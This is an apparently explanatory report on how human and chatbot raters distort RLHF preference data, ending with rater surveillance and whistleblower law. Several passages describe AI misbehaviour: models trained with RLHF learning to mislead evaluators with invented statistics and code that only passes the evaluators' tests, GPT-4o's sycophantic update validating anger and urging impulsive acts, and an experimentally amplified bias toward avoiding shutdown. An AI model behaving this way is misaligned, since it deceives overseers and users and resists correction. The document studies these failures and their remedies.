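A 2023 study estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. That figure is now largely out of date, and newer estimates vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and looked for signs of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers, and also cites a 2025 study in which Prolific participants reported their own AI use.

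| Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants, 2025 | Said they used AI for open-ended questions | 34% |
| 50 Prolific participants, 2026 | Flagged for AI use | 8% |
| 49 Mechanical Turk participants, 2026 | Flagged for AI use | 83.7% |
| 100 researchers, 2025–26 | Had noticed AI-written answers in their data | 44% |

With only 50 people, the 8% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk result is too high to be due to chance. Everyone in that group had an approval rating above 98%, so the platform's own ratings were little use for screening. About 41% also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or been the same person.

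The researchers surveyed probably missed some AI use, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience had noticed it. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

None of these figures covers raters at the big labelling vendors. One OpenAI contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which suggests the practice is common but doesn't give a rate.

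Raters who consult a chatbot can distort preference labels more than raters who click at random. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If 30 of 100 raters click at random, A still wins by about 64 to 36. If those 30 all consult the same chatbot and it prefers B, A gets only 49 votes and loses. The chatbot's choice may sometimes be the better one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which tested 165 crowdworkers on material from 14 earlier papers, found that language models agreed with other human annotators more than the crowdworkers did. But a developer that pays for human judgement needs to know if it has received a model's opinion instead, which it could have got directly.

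Multiple-choice answers have no writing style that could reveal chatbot use. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method for these tasks that builds on peer prediction, which scores people's answers against one another's when nobody knows the right ones. Measuring only how often raters agree would not be enough, because raters who secretly use the same chatbot agree very often.

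Careless work can have motives other than money. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and sometimes chose at random. This is rare first-hand evidence of sabotage, though the contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

### Subjects the rater doesn't know

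Fortune (2023) reported that Google relied on contractors without specific expertise to assess answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. Vendors have since recruited many more specialists, but the problem remains. 87% of US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they were regularly assigned tasks they lacked adequate training for. The respondents were not a random sample, and "inadequate training" could mean anything from an unfamiliar tool to a medical question.

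A rater who can't tell which answer gives the correct dose has to judge by something else, such as how confident each answer sounds. Many raters may therefore make the same mistake. Having several raters judge each item works well against scattered errors, but it can make a shared error slightly more common. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one, the majority of three raters will choose the wrong answer 65% of the time, and the majority of five 68% of the time.

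Requiring raters to pass a test is the natural remedy, provided the test matches the task. Someone could pass China's examination for raters and still know nothing about medicine. Developers could also let raters decline items outside their knowledge, but raters paid by the task would lose money each time they declined.

Even competent people make many mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited ten students with Python experience to decide whether programs written by a model were correct. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it, but they misjudged 31.3% of the programs. The researchers then trained the model on a reward that imitated human approval, which made its mistakes harder to spot.

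### Honest disagreement and unclear instructions

Raters who know the subject and do their best still often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that their raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group agreed 77% of the time. If every comparison divided raters to the same degree, 73% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each.

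*RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle ride bookings, asked two annotators which of two attempts at a task was more efficient, with ties allowed. They agreed on 18 of 23 pairs, or 78.3%. If they had chosen at random, with the same proportions of ties and wins, they would have agreed on about 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.658. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be between about 58% and 90%. Annotation was part of both annotators' jobs and the question was fairly factual, so there is little reason to expect raters to agree more often on which answer is kinder or wiser.

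Models that replace human raters also disagree with each other. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked the same answers and put roughly 74% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.48).

Raters sometimes disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that crowdworkers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, whether ambiguity was measured by disagreement among models or among other people. A developer that treats every disagreement as an error will therefore tend to penalise raters who were given ambiguous items.

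Quality control can make this worse. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how long everyday events last, collected five human annotations per task and estimated each worker's competence by comparing their answers with everyone else's. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring worker and repeated the process until agreement reached 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is reasonable for a question like how long a haircut takes, but for a question of values it could remove people who hold a minority view, and the rise in agreement would be easy to mistake for better data.

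Clearer instructions can resolve only some disagreements between raters. In its guide for Project Lily, OpenAI asks for answers that are "appropriately warm". One rater may reward a friendly greeting that another marks down as gushing. If examples in the guide lead them to agree, unclear wording caused the disagreement. If they understand the examples and still disagree, they want different things from a chatbot, and the developer has to decide whose preference to follow or train the model to reflect both. An examination would only show whether raters could apply the developer's choice.

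### Wrong answers that convince careful people

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, even when they are wrong. To test the effects of this, Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train small language models on reading comprehension and programming, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because the evaluators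 in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers to reading questions, which is worse than random guessing.

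The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain their errors. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the training, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. On the reading task, one model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on those tests.

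The models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had little time for a difficult task. More time or better tools might have reduced the errors. The researchers did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment doesn't show how much stricter qualifications would help. But it shows that people who seem suitable, try hard and have a financial reason to be accurate can still approve more wrong answers after a model is trained with RLHF.

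When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A developer can reward correctness only where a program or reliable answer key can check the result.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong lesson

Raters who always choose the better answer can still teach a model something harmful, because a preference label records which answer they chose but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, the reward model may learn to favour the brand as well as the quality.

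Hahm and colleagues call this "alignment tampering", because the model's own answers skew the data used to train it. To demonstrate it, they built a model that often responded to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the training pairs it ranked, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.2% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 0.12%. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. After RLHF, the share of the trained model's answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

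The researchers also tested nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and a wish to avoid being shut down. All nine became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

No rater in this experiment did anything wrong, so neither vetting nor training raters would have helped. Two special reward models, tried as remedies, limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but answer quality also improved much less. A test for detecting the problem raised false alarms 56% of the time. The bias did not grow when answers with and without the keyword were equally good, which suggests that developers could keep a bias from growing by comparing answers of equal quality, at least when they already suspect the bias.

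The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and they say it is still unknown whether such a link arises in ordinary training. If it does, a small amount of affected data may be enough to increase the bias. In one test, the bias grew about as much when only 5% of the preference data had the link.

### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

Some of the ratings that shape a model come from its users, whom no vendor hires or trains. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

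The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not measure how much the buttons contributed on their own.

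Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard test results were good, though none of the tests measured flattery, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

Vetting contractors would not have prevented this, because the users who clicked thumbs-up were giving their honest opinions. It was up to OpenAI to fix the problem, for example by testing for flattery and giving users' clicks less weight. Contract raters on Project Lily now help train ChatGPT to flatter less.

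### Estimating which labels are wrong

Developers can also adjust the training to allow for mistakes. Xu and colleagues estimate the chance that each individual label is the wrong way round, and then give doubtful labels less influence. Their method changes DPO to minimise

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the model's current estimate of the probability that the recorded winner is the better answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the estimated probability that the label is reversed. A small additional model calculates $\varepsilon$ from features such as the answers' length, since long answers may tire raters and lead to more mistakes.

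Suppose the model gives the recorded winner only a 20% chance of being the better answer. The table shows how strongly the label then pushes the model towards that answer.

| Estimated chance that the label is reversed | Strength of the push |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | −0.14 |

When a label has a 50% chance of being wrong, it carries no information and the method ignores it. Above 50%, the method treats the label as reversed and trains the model in the opposite direction.

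Xu and colleagues tested this in two public datasets by reversing the labels on items chosen by features such as length. They trained a small model with one billion parameters, and the next table shows how often a judge model preferred its answers after preference training to its answers before.

| Dataset | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | With estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 67% | 67% |
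| UltraFeedback | 10% | 60% | 68% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| HH_Golden | 0% | 87% | 89% |
| HH_Golden | 10% | 34% | 89% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 27% | 79% |

The third and fifth rows show that simple rules about how many errors are tolerable can mislead. Ordinary DPO did about as well on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed as with none, but collapsed on HH_Golden with 10% reversed. Errors that cluster in certain kinds of item can evidently do great harm in some datasets.

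The method did well partly because the researchers reversed labels in the kind of pattern it is designed to detect. It also relies on the model learning the general pattern in the data before the mistakes, which works when most labels are right. If most raters fall for the same convincing wrong answer, the mistake becomes the general pattern, and the method may instead flag the correct labels from the few raters who noticed the error.

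### Matching remedies to failures

A developer first has to identify the type of failure. It could mix in items with known answers and show each rater a few items twice. Someone who clicks at random will get about half of the comparisons with known answers wrong and contradict themselves on about half of the repeats. Someone who lacks knowledge will also fail the items with known answers but will tend to give the same answer twice. A rater with unusual values will pass both checks and differ from others only where there is no agreed answer. Someone who pastes everything into a good chatbot may also pass both checks. Easy test items won't reveal which raters would believe a persuasive wrong answer.

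Rules about individual raters are the main remedy for only two of the failures in this table.

| Failure | Main remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bought or shared accounts | Vetting, with identity checks repeated during the work | The owner passes each check and hands the work back |
| Spam and undeclared AI use | Technical correction, with hidden test items and comparisons between raters | Chatbots pass many of the tests |
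| Lack of knowledge | Qualification in the subject of the task | Competent people still miss errors |
| Unclear rules | Better instructions, with examples | Raters may still read new cases differently |
| Different values | None of the four, since the developer must choose whose preferences count | The choice may suit the developer more than the public |
| Convincing wrong answers | Technical correction, by rewarding answers that a program or answer key can check | Many questions have no such check |
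| Good answers that carry a bias | Technical correction, by comparing answers of equal quality | The developer has to suspect the bias first |
| Users who reward flattery | Technical correction, by giving their clicks less weight and testing for flattery | Popular models are tempting to release |

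## Whether pay, fatigue and secrecy affect the labels

Better working conditions probably improve some labels, but nobody appears to have shown that they make a trained model safer. If better conditions did make models safer, regulators could justify protecting raters on grounds of public safety as well as fairness. Experiments have found that clear instructions improve labels considerably and that higher pay helps on some tasks, but there is little evidence on fatigue or distress. Secrecy may do more harm, because a rater who notices a dangerous instruction often has no protected way to report it.

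### Pay

In 2009, Mason and Watts found in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not better work. People on higher rates also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them further. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reviews other studies, most of which also found no link between pay and quality.

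Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result with 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. Each worker received a base payment of $0.50 to look for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Some learned after accepting the task that they would get another $1 however well they did, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who were offered nothing extra. Offering the $1 only to workers who found at least 75% of the mistakes that others had found worked equally well and cost less.

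Ho and colleagues think the results differ because the tasks differ. People who spend longer proofreading usually find more mistakes, so higher pay improves quality if it leads them to put in more effort. On easy tasks, people already do well for low pay. Preference rating resembles proofreading when raters check two long answers for false claims, but not when they choose the friendlier of two greetings.

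Another result from the same experiment is some evidence against the argument that security improves work. The researchers told some workers that they would be paid if they found just one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, probably because those without it feared that the researchers would reject poor work. The guarantee made no clear difference to workers who could earn the quality bonus, so a developer could offer both.

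Changes in pay may affect label quality more than the level of pay does. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a quality bonus had no effect on its own. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, effort and quality rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. A vendor that cuts workers' pay partway through a project may therefore get worse labels.

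Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared the effects of pay and instructions. They had 307 people decide whether 100 photographs of building entrances showed barrier-free access for wheelchair users. Some could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
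| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| A general standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus available | 80.1% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |

Detailed rules helped much more than the bonus did, and the bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people who had those rules. However, one of the researchers had set the correct answers using the detailed rules, which require a ramp to have a handrail, so someone given only the general standard could be marked wrong for accepting a usable ramp without one. Part of the gain therefore came from knowing the researchers' definition rather than from seeing the pictures more accurately. Clear rules would probably affect preference rating similarly, by getting raters to apply the developer's idea of a good answer.

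No experiment appears to have varied raters' pay on preference comparisons and measured the effect on their labels. Liu, Cai and colleagues came closest in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). They gave 90 people real preference comparisons, but tested ways of checking their work rather than the effect of pay. They mixed in comparisons with clear answers, which are hard to tell from ordinary items. These comparisons separated careful raters from careless ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option".

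How a developer ties pay to such checks also matters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two pay schemes mathematically. The first is a bonus for passing a check, which gives raters a reason to do just enough to pass. With this bonus, the company's loss from not observing quality directly shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checked items. If pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Checking 100 items instead of 25 would cut the loss by about 58% under the first scheme and 75% under the second. These rates assume an idealised rater who weighs money against effort.

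### Time limits, fatigue and training

Studies of time limits have mostly used quicker tasks than preference rating. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) took answers from an earlier image-labelling study and counted any that came after a hypothetical time limit as wrong. Longer limits brought smaller and smaller gains in accuracy, and people got some images wrong however long they looked. A rater comparing two research reports has to read both and check their claims, which takes far longer than recognising an object, so extra time would probably keep improving accuracy for much longer.

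Evidence on fatigue comes from small studies. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs became more common. This pattern is consistent with tired annotators no longer thinking about each text.

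However, the texts themselves could have produced the longer runs. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label later applies to 60% of the texts and the others to 20% each, the average rises to about 1.8 even if no one is tired. To separate this effect from fatigue, an experiment would need to give the same texts to different people at different points in their shifts.

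*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. This task is closer to rating chatbot answers, but the study took place in a laboratory with people from one large technology company. A tired rater who keeps choosing the answer on the left would add random errors if the developer shuffles the answers, and a consistent bias if it doesn't.

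Experience seems to help, though less than clear instructions do. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that experienced crowdworkers produced better labels but were still inconsistent. The workers may have improved with practice, or the weaker ones may have left. In the wheelchair-access experiment, detailed rules had roughly six times the effect of previous annotation experience and three times that of a university degree. A developer that hires better-qualified people but gives them vague instructions may therefore gain little.

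### Disturbing and repeated material

Professional content moderators can be more likely to judge a claim true if they have seen it before. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. They rated how interesting 16 news headlines were, then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, asking about accuracy from the start prevented this effect for false headlines.

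This matters for raters who see the same false claim in many answers, and the remedy is simple. But the headlines were about COVID-19 and not especially disturbing, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of violent or sexual material.

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people moderate hateful comments for a fictional news site. Some saw the original comments, while others saw versions that hid the target or softened the language. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. Participants said in interviews that the changes helped, but the changes did not measurably reduce fatigue or negative emotion. Because measured distress did not fall, the experiment could not show whether less distressed people make better decisions.

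*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* also found that blurring disturbing images or removing their colour did not prevent anxiety or low mood, even when viewers chose those settings. Limiting how much disturbing material people see may work better, but that needs testing. Other research, such as *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a survey of 166 outsourced moderators, measures post-traumatic stress and depression. These harms are reasons to protect people whether or not their decisions get worse.

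In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under prolonged strain may favour answers that immediately and unconditionally validate an upset user over answers that offer comfort and then suggest help. They have no direct evidence of this, but they explain how a small shift in preference labels could affect a model.

Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer in those cases. If raters would otherwise split evenly, they would choose that answer in 53% of all comparisons, which gives it a fitted score advantage of about 0.12. With the illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1 from the earlier example, the trained model would give the validating answer 77% of the time in a choice between the two. As with other shared errors, hiring more raters under the same conditions would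 not remove the shift, and testing the reward model against their other labels would not reveal it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for validation would grow with cumulative exposure to disturbing material, but only a developer or vendor with records of each rater's work could check this. Their planned pilot study would use public models, so it could measure how models respond to upset users but could not show whether raters' distress caused those responses.

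### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody appears to have traced the effect of raters' working conditions on a trained model's behaviour. Individual labels are so hard to trace through training that a developer would have to run an experiment to measure that effect.

To test whether working conditions affect the labels, a developer could take 400 raters already working on a project and randomly give half of them better conditions, such as paid waiting time, longer deadlines and a limit on disturbing items. Nobody would be worse off than before. Each group would judge the same 40,000 pairs of answers, 200 per rater, with the same instructions. The developer would then train several models on each group's labels, because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance. Testers would check every model for flattery, false claims and harmful advice without knowing which group's labels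 it was trained on.

Suppose better conditions reduced the share of flattering choices from 53% to 50%. With 40,000 labels per group, this difference would be easy to detect if every label were independent. But one rater's labels tend to resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.05 between them, the difference would be only about 2.6 times its standard error, so the experiment would probably detect it. If the labels differed but the models trained on them behaved alike, the public-safety argument would be weaker, though raters would still have a claim to fair treatment.

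### What raters say about deadlines

Many US data workers have a target time for each task. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with target times said they were often too short to complete the task accurately. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers said that higher pay and bonuses made them try harder, although one warned that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

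This testimony is good evidence that many raters feel rushed, and it suggests where a developer should look for errors, but it is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong. Neither survey appears to have checked respondents' answers against their work, and people may misjudge their own accuracy. Workers who want better pay also have a reason to emphasise the harm to quality, and vendors have a reason to deny it. A developer could settle many of these disputes by having other people relabel a sample of the rushed items with no deadline.

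### Secrecy and warnings from raters

Hiding a project's purpose from raters behind a code name probably reduces their accuracy only slightly, if at all. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) found that telling people they were marking tumour cells for medical research improved the accuracy of US workers by 3.9% but had no effect in India. The US result was only marginally significant.

Secrecy could do more damage by discouraging raters from reporting problems. A rater may see that a scoring guide rewards a harmful answer long before anyone tests the finished model. Rothschild and colleagues argue that workers are well placed to report problems such as groups missing from a dataset, but that the people who commission the work have actively discouraged this. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be free to organise without fear of breaching restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

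Some confidentiality is necessary because contractors on projects such as Project Lily read private conversations. But a confidentiality agreement can protect a user's medical history and still let a rater report a dangerous instruction to a regulator.

In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's Bard chatbot through the vendor Appen, wrote to the US Congress to warn that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". About two weeks later, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues. The six said Appen was punishing them for speaking out. The timing does not prove this, and they had also campaigned for better pay. The case does not show whether the warning was correct, but the dismissals gave other raters who saw them a reason to keep quiet.

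Few cases like this are public, perhaps because raters rarely see anything dangerous or because they rarely dare to report it. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan's study of trauma and silencing among Meta's outsourced moderators in Nairobi, part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, suggests that fear is part of the explanation, at least for content moderation.

### Whether whistleblower laws cover raters

European law protects contractors who report certain dangers, while California's law on advanced AI leaves them out.

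| Law | Vendor's employee | Self-employed rater | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not covered | Not covered | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 |
| California's general whistleblower law | Covered | Not covered | Breaches of the law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covered | Covered | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would be covered | Would be covered | AI-related lawbreaking, security flaws and serious dangers |

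SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. Its whistleblower protection, in California's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Few raters have that responsibility. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists their removal among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

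According to the text on FindLaw, the law bars developers from punishing covered employees for certain reports or using contracts to prevent those reports. These duties apply to developers, so they probably don't protect a vendor's staff. Even a covered employee is protected only with reasonable cause to believe that their report reveals a breach of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A scoring guide that encouraged flattery would be very unlikely to qualify.

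SB 53 also requires developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The law gives raters no right to use that channel.

California's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it also excludes contractors and covers only reports of lawbreaking. It could therefore protect a vendor's employee who reported an illegal practice, but not one who reported a dangerous but legal practice. An independent contractor would first have to persuade a court that the vendor should have classified them as an employee. The misclassification lawsuits may therefore affect who can safely report a problem, as well as who gets paid for waiting.

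The EU Whistleblower Directive covers self-employed people and anyone who works under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that Act. A rater who reasonably believed that a developer had broken the Act could report it through the proper channels, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally prevent this. The rater would still need to link the problem to a specific legal duty, since a harmful answer does not by itself prove a breach. A rater in Nairobi might also struggle to use European law against a Kenyan vendor.

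The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects contractors from liability under trade-secret law when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government in confidence, but it does not stop a vendor from closing their accounts.

A vendor can also punish a rater by offering them fewer tasks, without closing their account. This would be hard to prove when work is irregular for everyone. A right to report would therefore protect raters much better if investigators could see how the vendor allocated work before and after the report.

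## What vetting would cost and whom it could reach

Vetting every rater would probably shut out far more honest people than saboteurs. Checks limited to people with unusual influence or access are easier to defend. They also fit better with European privacy law, which restricts how companies use face scans and criminal records.

### The checks Outlier already runs

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, alleging that its treatment of raters on Outlier breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Outlier has more than 900,000 "freelance" workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports that noyb brought each complaint on behalf of one worker.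 Two went to the regulator in Austria and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes charge of all five.

The complaints object to trackers that send raters' information to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook while the raters work. A Dutch worker who recorded their browser's traffic on 22 May 2026 found connections to seven tracking services, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that one of these services, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, reports up to 19 trackers.

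Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to the verification company Persona. According to the complaints, these checks are invasive and Outlier repeats them without explanation. Four workers asked Scale AI for a copy of their data and got no answer, noyb says. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to reply.

DiPLab, a Paris-based research group that worked with noyb on the complaints, found in its own report on surveillance by AI training platforms that the tracking data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. According to a summary produced with ChatGPT in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the report draws on about 35 interviews in 13 European countries, the browser traffic of 11 workers and 94 annotation manuals. Traffic from 11 workers can show that tracking happened but not how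 many of the 900,000 it affected. It also can't show whether a worker had agreed to be tracked, so regulators would need Scale AI's own consent records.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator appears to have ruled on the complaints as of early December 2026.

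Some of the tools serve those purposes much better than others. Comparing a face with a passport could catch someone who has rented an account, but sending Facebook data on which page a rater has open seems unlikely to catch anyone. A vetting rule could require the passport check and ban the sharing of page data.

Outlier monitors workers' screens on some projects, which is closer to how nuclear plants continuously monitor their staff. According to a company notice described in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the monitoring tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include other browser tabs and personal messages. Scale AI normally deletes screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. If software detects a problem, workers can lose their account or their pay, in severe cases because of a single screenshot.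 Workers can refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects.

Outlier's identity checks have not stopped the black market in accounts that AlgorithmWatch found, although the trade might be larger without them.

### What privacy law allows

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for collecting personal data. One is consent, but people must give it freely, and it is doubtful that they do when refusing means losing paid work. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the worker's rights. Scale AI stressed consent in its public reply, but Popular AI points out that Scale's notice for the screen-monitoring tool relies on legitimate interests.

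The checks most relevant to vetting face tighter limits.

| Check | Main limit in the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Matching a rater's face to an identity document by measuring it | Needs explicit consent or another specific exception |
| Looking at a criminal record | Allowed only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it |
| Monitoring screens or keystrokes | Needs a legal basis, and the company may collect only what the purpose requires |
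| Letting software alone suspend someone | Generally banned if the effect on the person is serious, with some exceptions |

A vendor that demands criminal records on its own initiative may therefore break the law in an EU country where the check would be legal if a statute required it. A vetting statute could authorize the check, but it would need safeguards, and a court could still strike it down as disproportionate. The EU's Platform Work Directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to identify a worker by searching a database of faces, although they may compare a worker's face with a picture the worker supplied.

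Regulators have fined large employers for collecting too much information about their staff. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes a €32 million fine that France imposed in 2023 on Amazon's warehouse business, which had used handheld scanners to monitor staff. A German regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for keeping details of employees' health and family problems. Investigating a rater's debts and reputation, as the nuclear industry does with its staff, could easily produce a similar file.

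Fining a company with no European base is harder. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the US facial recognition company Clearview AI, accusing it of repeatedly breaking the GDPR and evading fines, according to Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* (2025). Scale AI may be easier to pressure, because it needs European workers and sells to companies with large European businesses.

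Britain may add its own rules. Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026) reports that the government is consulting on technology that monitors or manages workers. In the United States, Gelman and colleagues describe a patchwork of state laws that leaves many workers unprotected.

### A hypothetical check on 900,000 raters

Suppose 0.1% of Outlier's 900,000 raters, or 900 people, are malicious. Nobody knows the real share, so this figure is only an illustration. If a background check caught 90% of malicious raters and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, it would catch 810 malicious raters, miss 90, and wrongly flag 44,955 of the 899,100 honest raters.

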